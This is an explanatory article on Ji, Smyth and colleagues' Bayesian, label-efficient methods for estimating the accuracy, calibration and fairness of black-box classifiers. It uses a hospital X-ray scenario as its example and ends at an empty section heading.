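# Padhraic Smyth's work on assessing black-box classifiers with few labels

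## The problem: judging a model you cannot look inside

Padhraic Smyth is a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who works on machine learning and applied statistics. He joined the faculty in 1996 after eight years at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to his UC Irvine biography page, *Padhraic Smyth*. UC Irvine reported that he and Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist also at Irvine, had been discussing their projects since the early 2000s, and that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation funded two of their joint proposals, one of them on assessing machine learning algorithms once they are in use. Two doctoral students in computer science, Disi Ji and Robert Logan, joined them, and the work led to Ji, Logan and colleagues' *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (2021), a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

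A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as news stories into topics or X-rays into diagnoses. It is a black box when its user sees only the inputs and outputs. Suppose a hospital buys a chest X-ray classifier from a company. For each image, the software returns one of ten findings and a probability. The hospital does not know how the company trained the model or what the training images looked like, and it probably never will, for legal, economic or competitive reasons.

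The hospital has thousands of X-rays and can easily run them all through the classifier, but it lacks the correct answers, or labels. Each label takes a radiologist's time. Ji and colleagues had this sort of case in mind, diagnostic imaging at a particular hospital, and researchers still use it as a test bed. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) simulates it with a ready-made chest X-ray classifier, a large set of images and a limit on how many labels the user may request.

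### Why the vendor's accuracy figure does not settle it

The company will have an accuracy figure, which may be correct for its own test patients, but the hospital has different patients.

The simplest way to misjudge a model, even one with no fault, is to test it on a different mix of patients from the one it will meet in use. In advice to radiologists in *ESR Essentials*, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) note that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use samples in which about half the patients have the disease, because a lower share would require a much larger sample. Suppose a tool correctly identifies 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it. Its accuracy is 90% whatever the mix of patients. In the half-and-half sample, 90% of its positive results are correct. On a ward where 2% of patients have the disease, only about 16% are correct, and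 a tool that called everyone healthy would be more accurate, at 98%.

A recent study of a real product provides a less dramatic and probably more typical example. Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The first version, which hundreds of hospitals had installed, did poorly in several outside checks. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the second version through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four systems got 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's figure held up, but a hospital could not use it to choose an alarm threshold.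 To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to sound the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases than it intended. The thresholds differed even though every site had tuned the model on its own past patients.

Changes of equipment and population can do far worse damage. Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, trained networks on American mammograms and tested four of them on Chinese, Indian and British ones. All four lost between 0.165 and 0.320 of AUC. The network that did best on American images fell from 0.867 to 0.547 on the Indian ones, where 0.5 is chance. These were research models with a single training source, and the scanners and disease rates changed along with the patients, so nobody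 can tell how much of the loss each change caused. A pooled review of 89 radiology studies, which Gabbualoy and colleagues cite, put the median loss near 0.03. Most hospitals would therefore lose little by trusting the vendor's claims, but a hospital cannot tell whether it is one of them without labels of its own.

### Scores, groups and calibration

For each input x the classifier produces one probability per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and that highest probability is the score:

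s(x) = the largest of p(class 1 | x), …, p(class K | x)

If the software gives pneumonia 0.80 and spreads the remaining 0.20 over the other nine findings, it predicts pneumonia with a score of 0.80. Many writers call this score the model's confidence, and one can read it as the model's estimate of its own accuracy, the share of its predictions that match the label. The hospital has a score for every X-ray in its archive at no cost, but the scores may not reflect the model's actual accuracy.

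A group is a subset of the inputs that the user assesses separately. Ji and colleagues mostly group inputs by predicted class or by score range, called a bin. Groups can also be based on a patient's sex or race. The hospital can sort its X-rays into such groups without labels, because the information it needs is already in the software's output or the patient's record. It therefore knows the size of each group before a radiologist looks at any X-rays.

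The method treats each label as correct, but real labels are less reliable than that. The chest X-ray collection used in the OPAL experiment marks some findings "uncertain", and the researchers left those out. Wong and colleagues used an automatic rule to label sepsis. The rule made a study of that size feasible, but its labels do not always match a doctor's review of the chart.

A classifier is calibrated when its scores agree with its accuracy, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins of similar score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by p_b, the share of predictions in bin b:

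ECE = Σ_b p_b · |accuracy_b − score_b|

Say the hospital has labels for 100 predictions, and they fall into two bins.

| Average score | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.40 × 0.00 = 0.00 |

Of the 100 answers, 79 are right, so accuracy is 79%, and ECE is 0.06. All of the calibration error is in the high-scoring bin, where a busy department would be most tempted to skip the second look. Going by the scores, the department would expect three mistakes among the 60 answers in that bin, but there are nine.

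The bin with no gap may also be miscalibrated for some patients. Suppose its 40 X-rays came from 20 men and 20 women, and the classifier was right on 18 of the men and 10 of the women. Accuracy is then 0.90 for the men, which is 0.20 above the score, and 0.50 for the women, which is 0.20 below it, so the two errors cancel in the total. This is a good reason to compute ECE separately for each group. Ji and colleagues do this by splitting the inputs first by group and then by score.

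A classifier can be accurate without being well calibrated, and the reverse. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 of 100 X-rays and gives every answer a score of 0.70. It is very accurate, but its ECE is 0.25. Another gives every answer a score of 0.55 and is right 55 times in 100. Its ECE is zero, but it is too inaccurate to use on patients. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each class. That model is calibrated, but its accuracy is at chance level.

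The same thing happens, less severely, in trained networks. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094 for a network called ConvNeXt, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt was more accurate, but its scores were less trustworthy. However, the newer networks in that study tended to give scores that were too low, which is often the safer error in medicine.

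In the older networks that Ji and colleagues examined, the classes on which a classifier was least accurate also tended to be the worst calibrated. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result above, which compared whole models rather than classes within a single model. *MVC-Bench* (2026), which covers medical models that handle both images and text, found that the correlation between accuracy and ECE could be positive or negative, depending on the network and on the technique used to adjust its scores. The hospital therefore has to measure both accuracy and calibration. It can use the same labels for both, since each label shows whether an answer was right and the results can be tallied by class or by score.

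Calibration also tends to worsen when a classifier is used in a new place. In the mammography study, the best-calibrated network had an ECE of 0.055 on American images, while the worst results abroad were above 0.40. Gabbualoy and colleagues tried a standard correction that rescales all the scores by a single number. When they fitted that number on the American data, the correction lowered ECE by at most 0.05. They concluded that safe use still requires local labels.

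### What the hospital might want to know

Ji and colleagues divide assessment into three tasks. They write θ for the quantity the user wants to measure, such as accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) or the expected cost of mistakes, and θ_g for its true value in group g.

*Estimation* means putting a number on every group. The hospital wants the accuracy of the classifier on each of the ten findings, perhaps to print next to the software's answers. Ji and colleagues judge a set of estimates by its root mean squared error, in which p_g is the share of inputs in group g and θ̂_g is the estimate:

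RMSE = √( Σ_g p_g (θ_g − θ̂_g)² )

Because of the weights, an error of ten percentage points counts for more on a common finding than on a rare one. A doctor might object if the rare finding is the deadly one. For such cases, the framework also has a cost measure, in which the user decides how heavily each kind of mistake counts.

*Identification* means finding the groups at the extreme, usually the worst. Here the hospital wants to know which two findings the classifier gets wrong most often, so it can send those X-rays to a second reader. It does not much care whether the accuracy on the other eight is 88% or 93%, so any labels used to settle that are wasted.

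*Comparison* means determining whether a classifier really performs differently on two groups. The hospital asks whether the classifier is less accurate on women than on men. The user chooses a margin below which a difference does not matter (five percentage points in the paper's experiments), and the assessment finds that accuracy is lower for women, higher, or practically the same. The obvious use is checking fairness. In *Label-efficient Bayesian Assessment of Black-box Classifiers*, a dissertation that Smyth supervised, Ji wanted users to be able to run these checks in a way "separate and independent from the claims" of whoever trained the model.

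None of this would be hard with unlimited labels, but suppose the radiologists only have time to provide 200. Spread evenly over ten findings, that is 20 labels each. If the classifier's true accuracy on a finding is 80%, 20 labels leave a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so findings with true accuracies of 75% and 85% will quite often be ranked in the wrong order. Ji and colleagues address the shortage with Bayesian estimation, which combines the labels with a starting guess, and with a rule for choosing which X-rays to label next.

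Choosing what to label is an old idea from active learning, where the purpose is to train a classifier on fewer labels. The hospital instead uses labels to assess a fixed classifier, which affects which X-rays a radiologist should label. Someone training a model may benefit from labeling the images closest to the border between two findings, but accuracy on those images would make the classifier look much worse than it is on ordinary patients. Ji and colleagues therefore use their rule only to choose the group, then draw an X-ray from it at random.

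Calling the model "fixed" also assumes that the vendor won't change it. If the company ships an update, the labels stay correct because they describe the X-rays, but the old accuracy estimates no longer apply. The hospital would have to run its labelled images through the new version, and a sample chosen to suit the old version's groups may not represent the new version's groups fairly.

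## Estimating accuracy and calibration from few labels

Suppose a radiologist checks ten X-rays that a hospital's classifier labeled as pneumonia and finds that seven labels were correct. This suggests the classifier is 70% accurate on that finding, but one that is right only half the time would get at least seven out of ten about once in six tries. Ji and colleagues therefore compute a probability distribution over the classifier's possible accuracies. This is a standard method, and for accuracy it only requires counting the classifier's correct and incorrect labels.

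### The Beta update

The user starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what they believe about the accuracy θ before seeing any labels. The labels turn it into a second distribution, the posterior. Ji and colleagues use a Beta distribution as the prior. Beta(α, β) covers the numbers between 0 and 1, has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1), and has mean α/(α+β). If the classifier's accuracy is θ, the probability of r right answers out of n is proportional to θ^r · (1−θ)^(n−r). Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution:

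Beta(α, β) → Beta(α + r, β + n − r)

α and β can be read as the numbers of right and wrong answers that the user pretends to have seen already. Under Beta(1,1), every accuracy is equally likely at the start. After seven right answers and three wrong ones, the distribution becomes Beta(8,4). Its mean is 8/12, or about 0.67, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.39 and 0.89. So after ten labels, the classifier's accuracy on pneumonia could still be below 50% or close to 90%.

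Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the same Beta(1,1) update for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred questions. The usual error bars, based on a normal approximation, have zero width when a model gets every question right. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, an older non-Bayesian formula, did as well as the Beta update in this simple case, but the Bayesian version makes it easier to include other information.

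The hospital does have other information: the classifier's scores on thousands of X-rays that nobody has labelled. Ji and colleagues use them to build an informative prior for each group g, centred on the group's average score s_g:

Beta(N₀ · s_g, N₀ · (1 − s_g)), with N₀ = 2

N₀ is the strength of the prior, expressed as a number of pretend labels. If the average score on pneumonia is 0.9 and N₀ is 2, the prior is Beta(1.8, 0.2). The radiologist's ten labels update it to Beta(8.8, 3.2), which has a mean of 0.73 and a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.93. The plain proportion, 0.70, lies between the two posterior means because the flat prior pulls the estimate toward 0.5 and the informative prior pulls it toward 0.9.

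The unlabelled X-rays provide only the average score in each group and the group's share of all inputs. Adding more unlabelled X-rays makes both numbers more precise, but the prior still has the same weight as two labels.

Posteriors also make it easy to compare groups. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses. Ji and colleagues ran ResNet-110, a standard image classifier of the late 2010s, on the dataset's 10,000 test photographs. With a flat prior, the posterior for accuracy was Beta(280,203), with mean 0.58, when the network predicted a class in the superclass "human", and Beta(351,162), with mean 0.68, for "trees". To compare the two groups, one repeatedly draws a value from each posterior and subtracts.

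The probability that the network's accuracy on "human" was lower at all is above 99.9%, and the probability that it was lower by more than the paper's five-point margin is 96%. The gap between "woman" and "man" was also about ten points, but those two classes had fewer labels, and the probability was only 82%. Even with all 10,000 labels, Ji and colleagues put the probability that "lizard" was the least accurate of the 100 classes at only 68%.

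### Confusion matrices and unequal costs

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, whereas a confusion matrix records how often each class was correct when the classifier predicted a given class. For each predicted class k, the unknown is now a list of probabilities θ_jk, one for each class j that could be correct. The prior on this list is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and updating it still only requires adding counts. Ji and colleagues give the prior a total weight of one label, spread evenly over the classes or, in the informative version, in proportion to the classifier's own probabilities.

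Suppose that of the ten X-rays called pneumonia, seven did show pneumonia, two were healthy and one showed a collapsed lung. With ten possible findings and an even prior, each count goes up by 0.1 and the total is 11. The estimated probability of a collapsed lung is 1.1/11, or 0.10. The user then chooses a cost c_jk for predicting k when the truth is j, and the expected cost of a prediction of k is

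cost_k = Σ_j c_jk · θ_jk

If a missed collapsed lung costs 20 and any other mistake costs 1, the expected cost per pneumonia prediction is about 2.25, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from one X-ray. Because cost estimates can depend heavily on a few rare labels, the spread of the posterior matters even more for cost than for accuracy. This spread can be estimated by drawing many lists of probabilities from the Dirichlet posterior and computing the expected cost for each.

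### Why calibration error is harder to estimate

For expected calibration error (ECE), Ji and colleagues put a Beta prior on the accuracy in each score bin and update it with the labels in that bin. Because the posterior for ECE has no closed form, they approximate it by repeatedly drawing one accuracy per bin from the updated distributions and computing ECE from those draws. On CIFAR-100 with 100 labels, this posterior covered the ECE of the full test set, while the usual estimate was much too high.

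The usual estimate of ECE tends to be too high because it takes the absolute value of each gap. Suppose a model's answers scored 0.8 are right exactly 80% of the time, and ten of them are labeled. Seven or nine may be right by chance, and either result counts as a gap of ten points. The true gap is zero, but the average measured gap is nearly ten points with ten labels and still about three with 100. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 examples and 15 bins, and the usual estimate consistently showed a large calibration error. They found the bias most severe for perfectly calibrated models, which makes good calibration hard to confirm.

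Drawing from the posterior does not fix this, because the gaps in every draw are also zero or more. The informative prior helps because it keeps each bin's estimated accuracy near its average score until there are enough labels to move the estimate.

Binning itself causes an error in the other direction. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a score of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. The average score and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin shows no gap, but every score in it is off by ten percentage points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning can make the calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. When they tested an image classifier on ImageNet, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed it was at least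 twice as high.

Finer bins hide less calibration error, but each has fewer labels and so gives a noisier estimate. Roelofs and colleagues found that the combined bias could be upward or downward, and that the best number of bins grew with the number of examples. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, prove that even in the simplest setting no estimator of calibration error is free of bias. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that for a squared version of ECE, no number of labels guarantees an accurate estimate without assumptions about how accuracy varies with the score. Ji and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the ten-bin ECE on the full test set as the true value, so their experiments leave out any error hidden inside the bins.

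### What the informative prior gains

Ji and colleagues compared the uniform and informative priors on five datasets, using ResNets for images and BERT, a language network from 2018, for text. They randomly chose which examples to label, repeated each experiment 1,000 times and averaged the errors. The table shows the results for the smallest label sets. The accuracy estimates used two labels per class, and their error is the root mean squared error in percentage points. The ECE estimates used 20 labels in all, or two per bin, and their error is a percentage of the true ECE.

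| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy error, uniform prior | Accuracy error, informative prior | ECE error, uniform prior | ECE error, informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 30.7 | 15.0 | 77% | 26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 199% | 52% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 384% | 86% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 20 | 23.9 | 12.3 | 54% | 40% |
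| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 14.9 | 2.0 | 900% | 118% |

The informative prior cut the accuracy error by roughly half or more on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, its error with 200 labels was lower than the uniform prior's with 500. The advantage shrank as labels accumulated, and at ten labels per class on CIFAR-100, the error was 10.9 with the informative prior and 13.3 with the uniform prior.

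The ECE results are less impressive than they look. Guessing that ECE is zero gives an error of exactly 100%, and so does the informative prior without any labels. Using 20 labels barely reduced this error on SVHN and increased it on DBpedia, where it was still 126% with 100 labels. The DBpedia classifier is right 99% of the time, so its ECE is small and a small absolute error is a large percentage error. Still, a user with 100 labels would learn little about calibration on DBpedia except that it is not terrible.

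Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from having any prior at all. The figures for the uniform prior look like plain proportions, not the Beta(1,1) means worked out above. On DBpedia, five right answers out of five would give a Beta(1,1) mean of 0.86, which is 13 points too low, but the reported error with five labels per class is only 3.5. (Ji and colleagues call their estimates posterior means in the main text and posterior maxima in the supplement. Under a flat prior, the maximum is the plain proportion.)

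Any prior makes an estimate from two labels more stable. If the true accuracy on a class is 70%, the plain proportion of two labels typically misses by 32 points, a Beta(1,1) mean by 19, and an informative prior centred on 0.8 by 17, so the scores themselves add very little in this example. They add much more on a dataset like DBpedia, where a prior centred on 50% would be badly wrong.

Ji and colleagues report even larger gains for confusion matrices, but these are hard to accept. On CIFAR-100 with two labels per class, they report that the informative prior's error was 0.077 times the error from using the classifier's scores alone. The matrix entries are probabilities, so the error from the scores cannot exceed √2, and the informative prior's error would be below 0.11. But for a class with 70% accuracy, two labels should leave an error of about 0.2 in the accuracy entry alone. The figures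 may be on a different scale from the one the paper defines.

### Should an audit start from the model's own scores?

An auditor might reasonably object that the informative prior is based on the scores of the very model being assessed. This is hard to reconcile with Ji's aim of an assessment independent of whoever trained the model. If a vendor's classifier gives inflated scores, the initial estimate of its accuracy will be too high.

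Ji and colleagues can reply that the prior is weak and that it helped even though all five classifiers' scores were overconfident to some degree on the full test sets. They also raised the prior's strength from 2 to 10 and 100 and judged their rankings of the least accurate classes to be fairly robust, although a stronger prior increased the number of labels needed to reveal miscalibration.

That is a good defence for the conditions they tested, but the test sets were standard ones that came with the training data. A hospital may see a much larger drop in accuracy. Suppose the classifier's average score on some finding is 0.95 but its accuracy on local patients is only 0.60. A prior of strength 2 counts as much as two labels, so the estimate averages 0.78 after two labels, 0.66 after ten and 0.61 after 50. With a prior of strength 100, it would still average 0.83 after 50 labels. A strength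 of 2 is fairly safe once each group has ten or more labels, but the prior helps most when there are fewer, and that is also when it can distort the estimate most. A cautious hospital could compute both posteriors and collect more labels if they disagree.

### Measuring fairness with unlabelled data

Fairness checks need far more labels than most users would guess. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated a classifier that catches 95% of positive cases in one group and 90% in the other. The smaller group made up 20% of the data, and 20% of the cases in each group were positive. A user would need at least 96,000 labels to have a 95% chance of estimating the five-point gap to within one point. The number is so high because this measure uses only positive cases, and those in the smaller group make up just 4% of the data.

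On real datasets with 50 to 200 labels, the usual estimates of such gaps were often two or three times too large, and many got the direction of the gap wrong. Beta posteriors show this uncertainty but do not reduce it much. In the fairness paper, Ji and colleagues therefore rely more on the unlabelled examples than the informative prior does. They use the labels to learn how to correct the classifier's scores, then apply the correction to every unlabelled example.

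The classifiers in this paper choose between two classes, and s here means the probability the classifier gives to the positive one. The correction is a curve with three parameters:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c − a·log s + b·log(1−s)))

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the curve leaves every score unchanged. With a = b = 0.5 and c = 0, it turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.1 into 0.25, which would suit an overconfident classifier. Each group has its own a, b and c, because a classifier may be overconfident about women but not about men. The model is hierarchical, with each group's parameters drawn from a shared distribution, so labels from other groups can inform the estimates for a group with few labels.

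After fitting the curves, Ji and colleagues compute the probability that the classifier is right on each unlabelled example. If the corrected score is 0.75 and the classifier predicts the positive class, the example counts as three-quarters of a right answer. For each group, they add these fractions to the number of right answers among the labelled examples and divide by the size of the group. They then subtract one group's accuracy from the other's. They repeat this for 800 draws of the parameters to get a posterior for the gap Δ.

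The estimate can only be as good as the curves. If f̄_g is the average fitted curve for group g, f*_g the perfect one and Δ* the true gap in accuracy, then

|E[Δ] − Δ*| ≤ ‖f̄_0 − f*_0‖ + ‖f̄_1 − f*_1‖

where each term on the right is the average distance between the two curves over that group's scores. If the curve for men is off by two points on average and the curve for women by three, the estimated gap is off by at most five. The bound explains why better calibration helps, but a user cannot compute it, because nobody knows the perfect curves. Adding unlabelled examples does not shrink it either. If no choice of a, b and c fits the classifier's miscalibration, some error will remain however large the archive is.

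Ji and colleagues tested the method on six datasets about people, including census, credit and criminal justice records, with four kinds of classifier. With ten labels, it estimated accuracy gaps better than plain proportions or Beta posteriors in all 40 combinations. For a logistic regression that predicts income from census data, the average error in the estimated accuracy gap between men and women was 19.1 points with plain proportions, 16.1 with Beta posteriors and 2.2 with corrected scores. The smallest improvement over Beta posteriors was on a dataset with 40 test examples, where the error fell from 17.7 to 14.6.

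Ten labels provide little information about a curve with three parameters per group, so most of that accuracy must come from the classifier's scores. A sensitivity test on the census data, this time comparing racial groups, supports this. When Ji and colleagues made the prior variances ten times smaller, which ties the curves closely to the original scores, the error with ten labels fell slightly for three of the four classifiers. It rose from 3.3 to 4.7 points for the fourth, a naive Bayes model. When they made the variances ten times larger, the errors rose to between 6 and 10 points, still well below the 18 or 19 points from Beta posteriors. The method therefore works well with ten labels when the classifier's scores are already decent.

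The shared distribution provided some protection when they were not. On one set of criminal justice records with 40 labels, separate curves for men and women gave an error of 30.9 points for naive Bayes, compared with 12.4 from Beta posteriors. The hierarchical version reduced the error to 6.9 points.

The advantage faded with more labels. At 1,000 labels, corrected scores had slightly larger errors than plain proportions for one census classifier, at 2.0 points against 1.6. The 95% intervals also became less reliable. For one network, they contained the true gap between racial groups in the census data 99.9% of the time with ten labels but 92.3% with 100. Ji and colleagues blame the curve's limited range of shapes, and suggest more flexible curves or a rule that shifts weight from the unlabelled examples to the labelled ones as labels accumulate.

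Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, have since made better use of unlabelled examples by combining the scores of several classifiers to infer each missing label. They compared their method with several others, including this Bayesian correction. With 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples, their method's error was 2.4 times lower than the next best method's. It benefits from having several classifiers for the same task, so a hospital with a single product would probably gain less.

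## Choosing which examples to label

In the examples so far, the radiologist labelled X-rays picked at random. Random picking spreads the labels over the findings in proportion to how common they are, even when the answer for some findings is already clear. Active assessment uses the labels collected so far to choose what to label next. Ji and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses which slot machine to play next while still learning how much each one pays. Each group is a machine, and labelling one of its examples is a play.

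### One step of the loop

Ji and colleagues use Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933. It needs a reward, a number for how useful a label from each group would be for the task at hand. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Draw one accuracy for each group from its posterior.
2. Treat the draws as true and pick the group with the greatest expected reward.
3. Pick an example from that group at random and have someone label it.
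4. Update that group's posterior.

Suppose the hospital wants to find the finding on which its classifier is least accurate, so a lower drawn accuracy means a higher reward. Three of the findings, with flat priors, currently look like this:

| Finding | Right so far | Posterior | Mean | 95% interval | This step's draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 12 of 20 | Beta(13,9) | 0.59 | 0.38 to 0.78 | 0.62 |
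| Fracture | 2 of 3 | Beta(3,2) | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Healthy | 18 of 20 | Beta(19,3) | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.88 |

Fracture has the lowest draw, so the radiologist gets an X-ray that the classifier called a fracture, even though fluid has the lower mean. If she finds no fracture, fracture's posterior becomes Beta(3,3), its mean drops to 0.50, and fracture looks like the weakest finding.

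A rule that always chose the finding with the lowest mean would have selected another fluid X-ray to label. It could have kept doing so as long as fluid's mean stayed below 0.60, leaving fracture with three labels. Thompson sampling picks fracture in nearly half the draws here because fracture's posterior is so wide. As labels come in, the posteriors narrow, and Thompson sampling concentrates on the findings that could plausibly rank last.

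The update has to compare the predicted class with the true label, as it does in the paper's main text. The pseudocode in the supplement, evidently by mistake, compares the predicted class with the class that defines the group. These always match, so every prediction would count as correct.

Ji and colleagues also tried two common alternatives to Thompson sampling. Epsilon-greedy follows the current estimates but picks a group at random a tenth of the time. The upper-confidence-bound method picks the group with the most extreme plausible value. Thompson sampling needed fewer labels than either to find the least accurate classes.

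### The reward for each task

For identification, the reward depends on which group the user wants to find. It is minus the drawn accuracy for the least accurate group, the drawn ECE for the least calibrated, and the drawn expected cost for the most costly. To find the ten worst groups, the user labels one example from each of the ten groups with the highest rewards.

When the task is to compare two groups, the posteriors give a probability for each possible verdict: lower, higher or practically the same. The largest of these probabilities is λ. The next example to label comes from whichever group is expected to raise λ more.

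For estimation, the reward is the expected drop in the group's posterior variance, multiplied by the group's share of inputs p_g. To see where this leads, suppose group g has n_g labels and a weak prior. The expected squared error, weighted by group size, is then about

Σ_g p_g · θ_g(1−θ_g) / n_g

One more label in group g lowers this sum by about p_g · θ_g(1−θ_g) / n_g². If that figure were higher for one group than for another, moving a label to the first would reduce the error. At the best allocation the figures are therefore equal, which gives

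n_g ∝ √( p_g · θ_g(1−θ_g) )

If two groups of equal size have accuracies of 0.5 and 0.95, the square roots of θ(1−θ) are 0.50 and 0.22, so about 70% of the labels should go to the first group and 30% to the second. The user doesn't know the accuracies in advance, but repeatedly labeling an example from the group with the largest expected drop in variance moves the labels toward this split as the accuracy estimates improve.

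However, the 70–30 split reduces the squared error by only 13% compared with an even split, or about 7% in root mean squared error. Even with this quite large difference in accuracy, choosing examples cleverly can improve the estimate only a little.

### Where it saved labels and where it did not

The largest reduction in labels came in finding the worst class. On ImageNet, Thompson sampling found the least accurate of 1,000 classes with 9.3% of the test labels, while random sampling with a flat prior needed 96.9%. The table shows the share of test labels needed on each dataset when both methods start from the informative prior.

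| Dataset | Least accurate class, random | Least accurate class, active | Least calibrated class, random | Least calibrated class, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 24.9% | 88.0% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet | 94.7% | 9.3% | 89.6% | 31.0% |
| SVHN | 89.8% | 82.8% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 55.4% | 16.9% | 69.0% | 27.9% |
| DBpedia | 7.6% | 11.6% | 27.9% | 8.1% |

Random sampling does badly on ImageNet because most of its labels go to classes that are clearly not the least accurate. On SVHN the classes are close in accuracy, so active selection can skip few of them. It still needed about 21,500 labels, even though SVHN has only ten classes, like the hospital's classifier. A hospital that can label only 200 examples is unlikely to identify the finding its classifier predicts least accurately, unless accuracy on that finding is much lower than on the rest.

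Active selection was slower in only one case, finding DBpedia's least accurate class. Once one class looks like the least accurate, Thompson sampling can choose too few examples from the next most likely candidate. That probably wasn't the cause here, because top-two Thompson sampling, a variant that corrects for this, performed almost identically to the standard method on all five datasets.

Active selection also helped when mistakes had unequal costs. When mistakes across CIFAR-100's superclasses cost ten times as much as others, it found the most costly class with about 1,400 labels, compared with 9,800 for random sampling with the same prior. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the paper's two cost schemes are identical when all mistakes cost the same, yet the reported label counts for active selection in that case are 5,000 under one and 2,200 under the other.

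When comparing two classes, active selection needed 5% to 35% fewer labels than random sampling with the same informative prior, though the SVHN difference was not statistically significant. Most of the reduction in labels came from the prior. On DBpedia, it cut the average number of labels from 217.5 to 4.3, and active selection cut that to 2.8. With so few labels, the result depends almost entirely on the classifier's own scores, which happened to be right.

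Active selection mostly improved accuracy estimates only slightly, as expected from the arithmetic above. With ten labels per class, it reduced the error on ImageNet from 9.5 to 9.4 points and raised it on CIFAR-100 from 10.9 to 11.4. It helped more on SVHN (4.7 to 3.1) and DBpedia (2.1 to 1.1). Ji and colleagues also report much lower errors for confusion matrices, but those figures have the scale problem described earlier.

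Active selection made estimates of ECE more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others. With 100 labels, it reduced the estimation error from 41% to 22% of the true ECE on ImageNet and from 81% to 37% on SVHN. It raised the error from 21.5% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 22.3% to 28.7% on 20 Newsgroups.

Ji and colleagues had no reward for ECE itself, so they chose labels to estimate the accuracy of each score bin and computed ECE from the results. The estimates of bin accuracy improved on both datasets, but the best labels for estimating bin accuracies are not quite the best for estimating ECE. The CIFAR-100 network was overconfident in every bin above a score of 0.3. When a classifier is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals its average score minus its overall accuracy. For estimating overall accuracy, the ideal number of labels per bin is proportional to p_b · √(θ_b(1−θ_b)),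 so it grows in direct proportion to the bin's size. Under the reward that Ji and colleagues used, the number grows only with the square root of the size. If one bin holds 80% of the predictions and another 20%, with equal accuracies, their rule splits the labels 67 to 33 instead of 80 to 20. It probably sent too many labels to small bins that hardly affect ECE.

### Knowing when to stop

All these label counts come from experiments in which the right answer was known. Ji and colleagues stopped counting labels once the estimates ranked the correct class first, judged by the full labelled test set. For comparisons, they stopped once λ came within 5% of its value on that set. A hospital has no such set, so it could reach the right answer after 200 labels without knowing it.

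The obvious substitute is to stop when the posterior probability that one group is the worst reaches, say, 95%. Labeling would never have stopped under this rule on CIFAR-100, because the probability for "lizard" reached only 68% even with the full test set. A more practical rule would be to stop when the chosen group is very likely to be within a few points of the worst. The posteriors are enough to compute this, but Ji and colleagues did not test it.

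### Independent groups and a fixed environment

The method treats groups as independent, so a label from one group doesn't change the estimates for the others. This wastes information when groups are related. If a classifier does badly on three breeds of terrier, it is probably worse than average on a fourth, but the method needs labels from the fourth to detect this. Ji and colleagues leave shared structure between groups to future work.

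The method also assumes that the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. Suppose the hospital has 100 labels on one finding, and the classifier was right on 90 of those examples. A new scanner then reduces its accuracy to 60%. After 50 more labels, the posterior mean would still be about 0.80, because the old labels count as much as the new ones.

### Errors along a variable nobody grouped by

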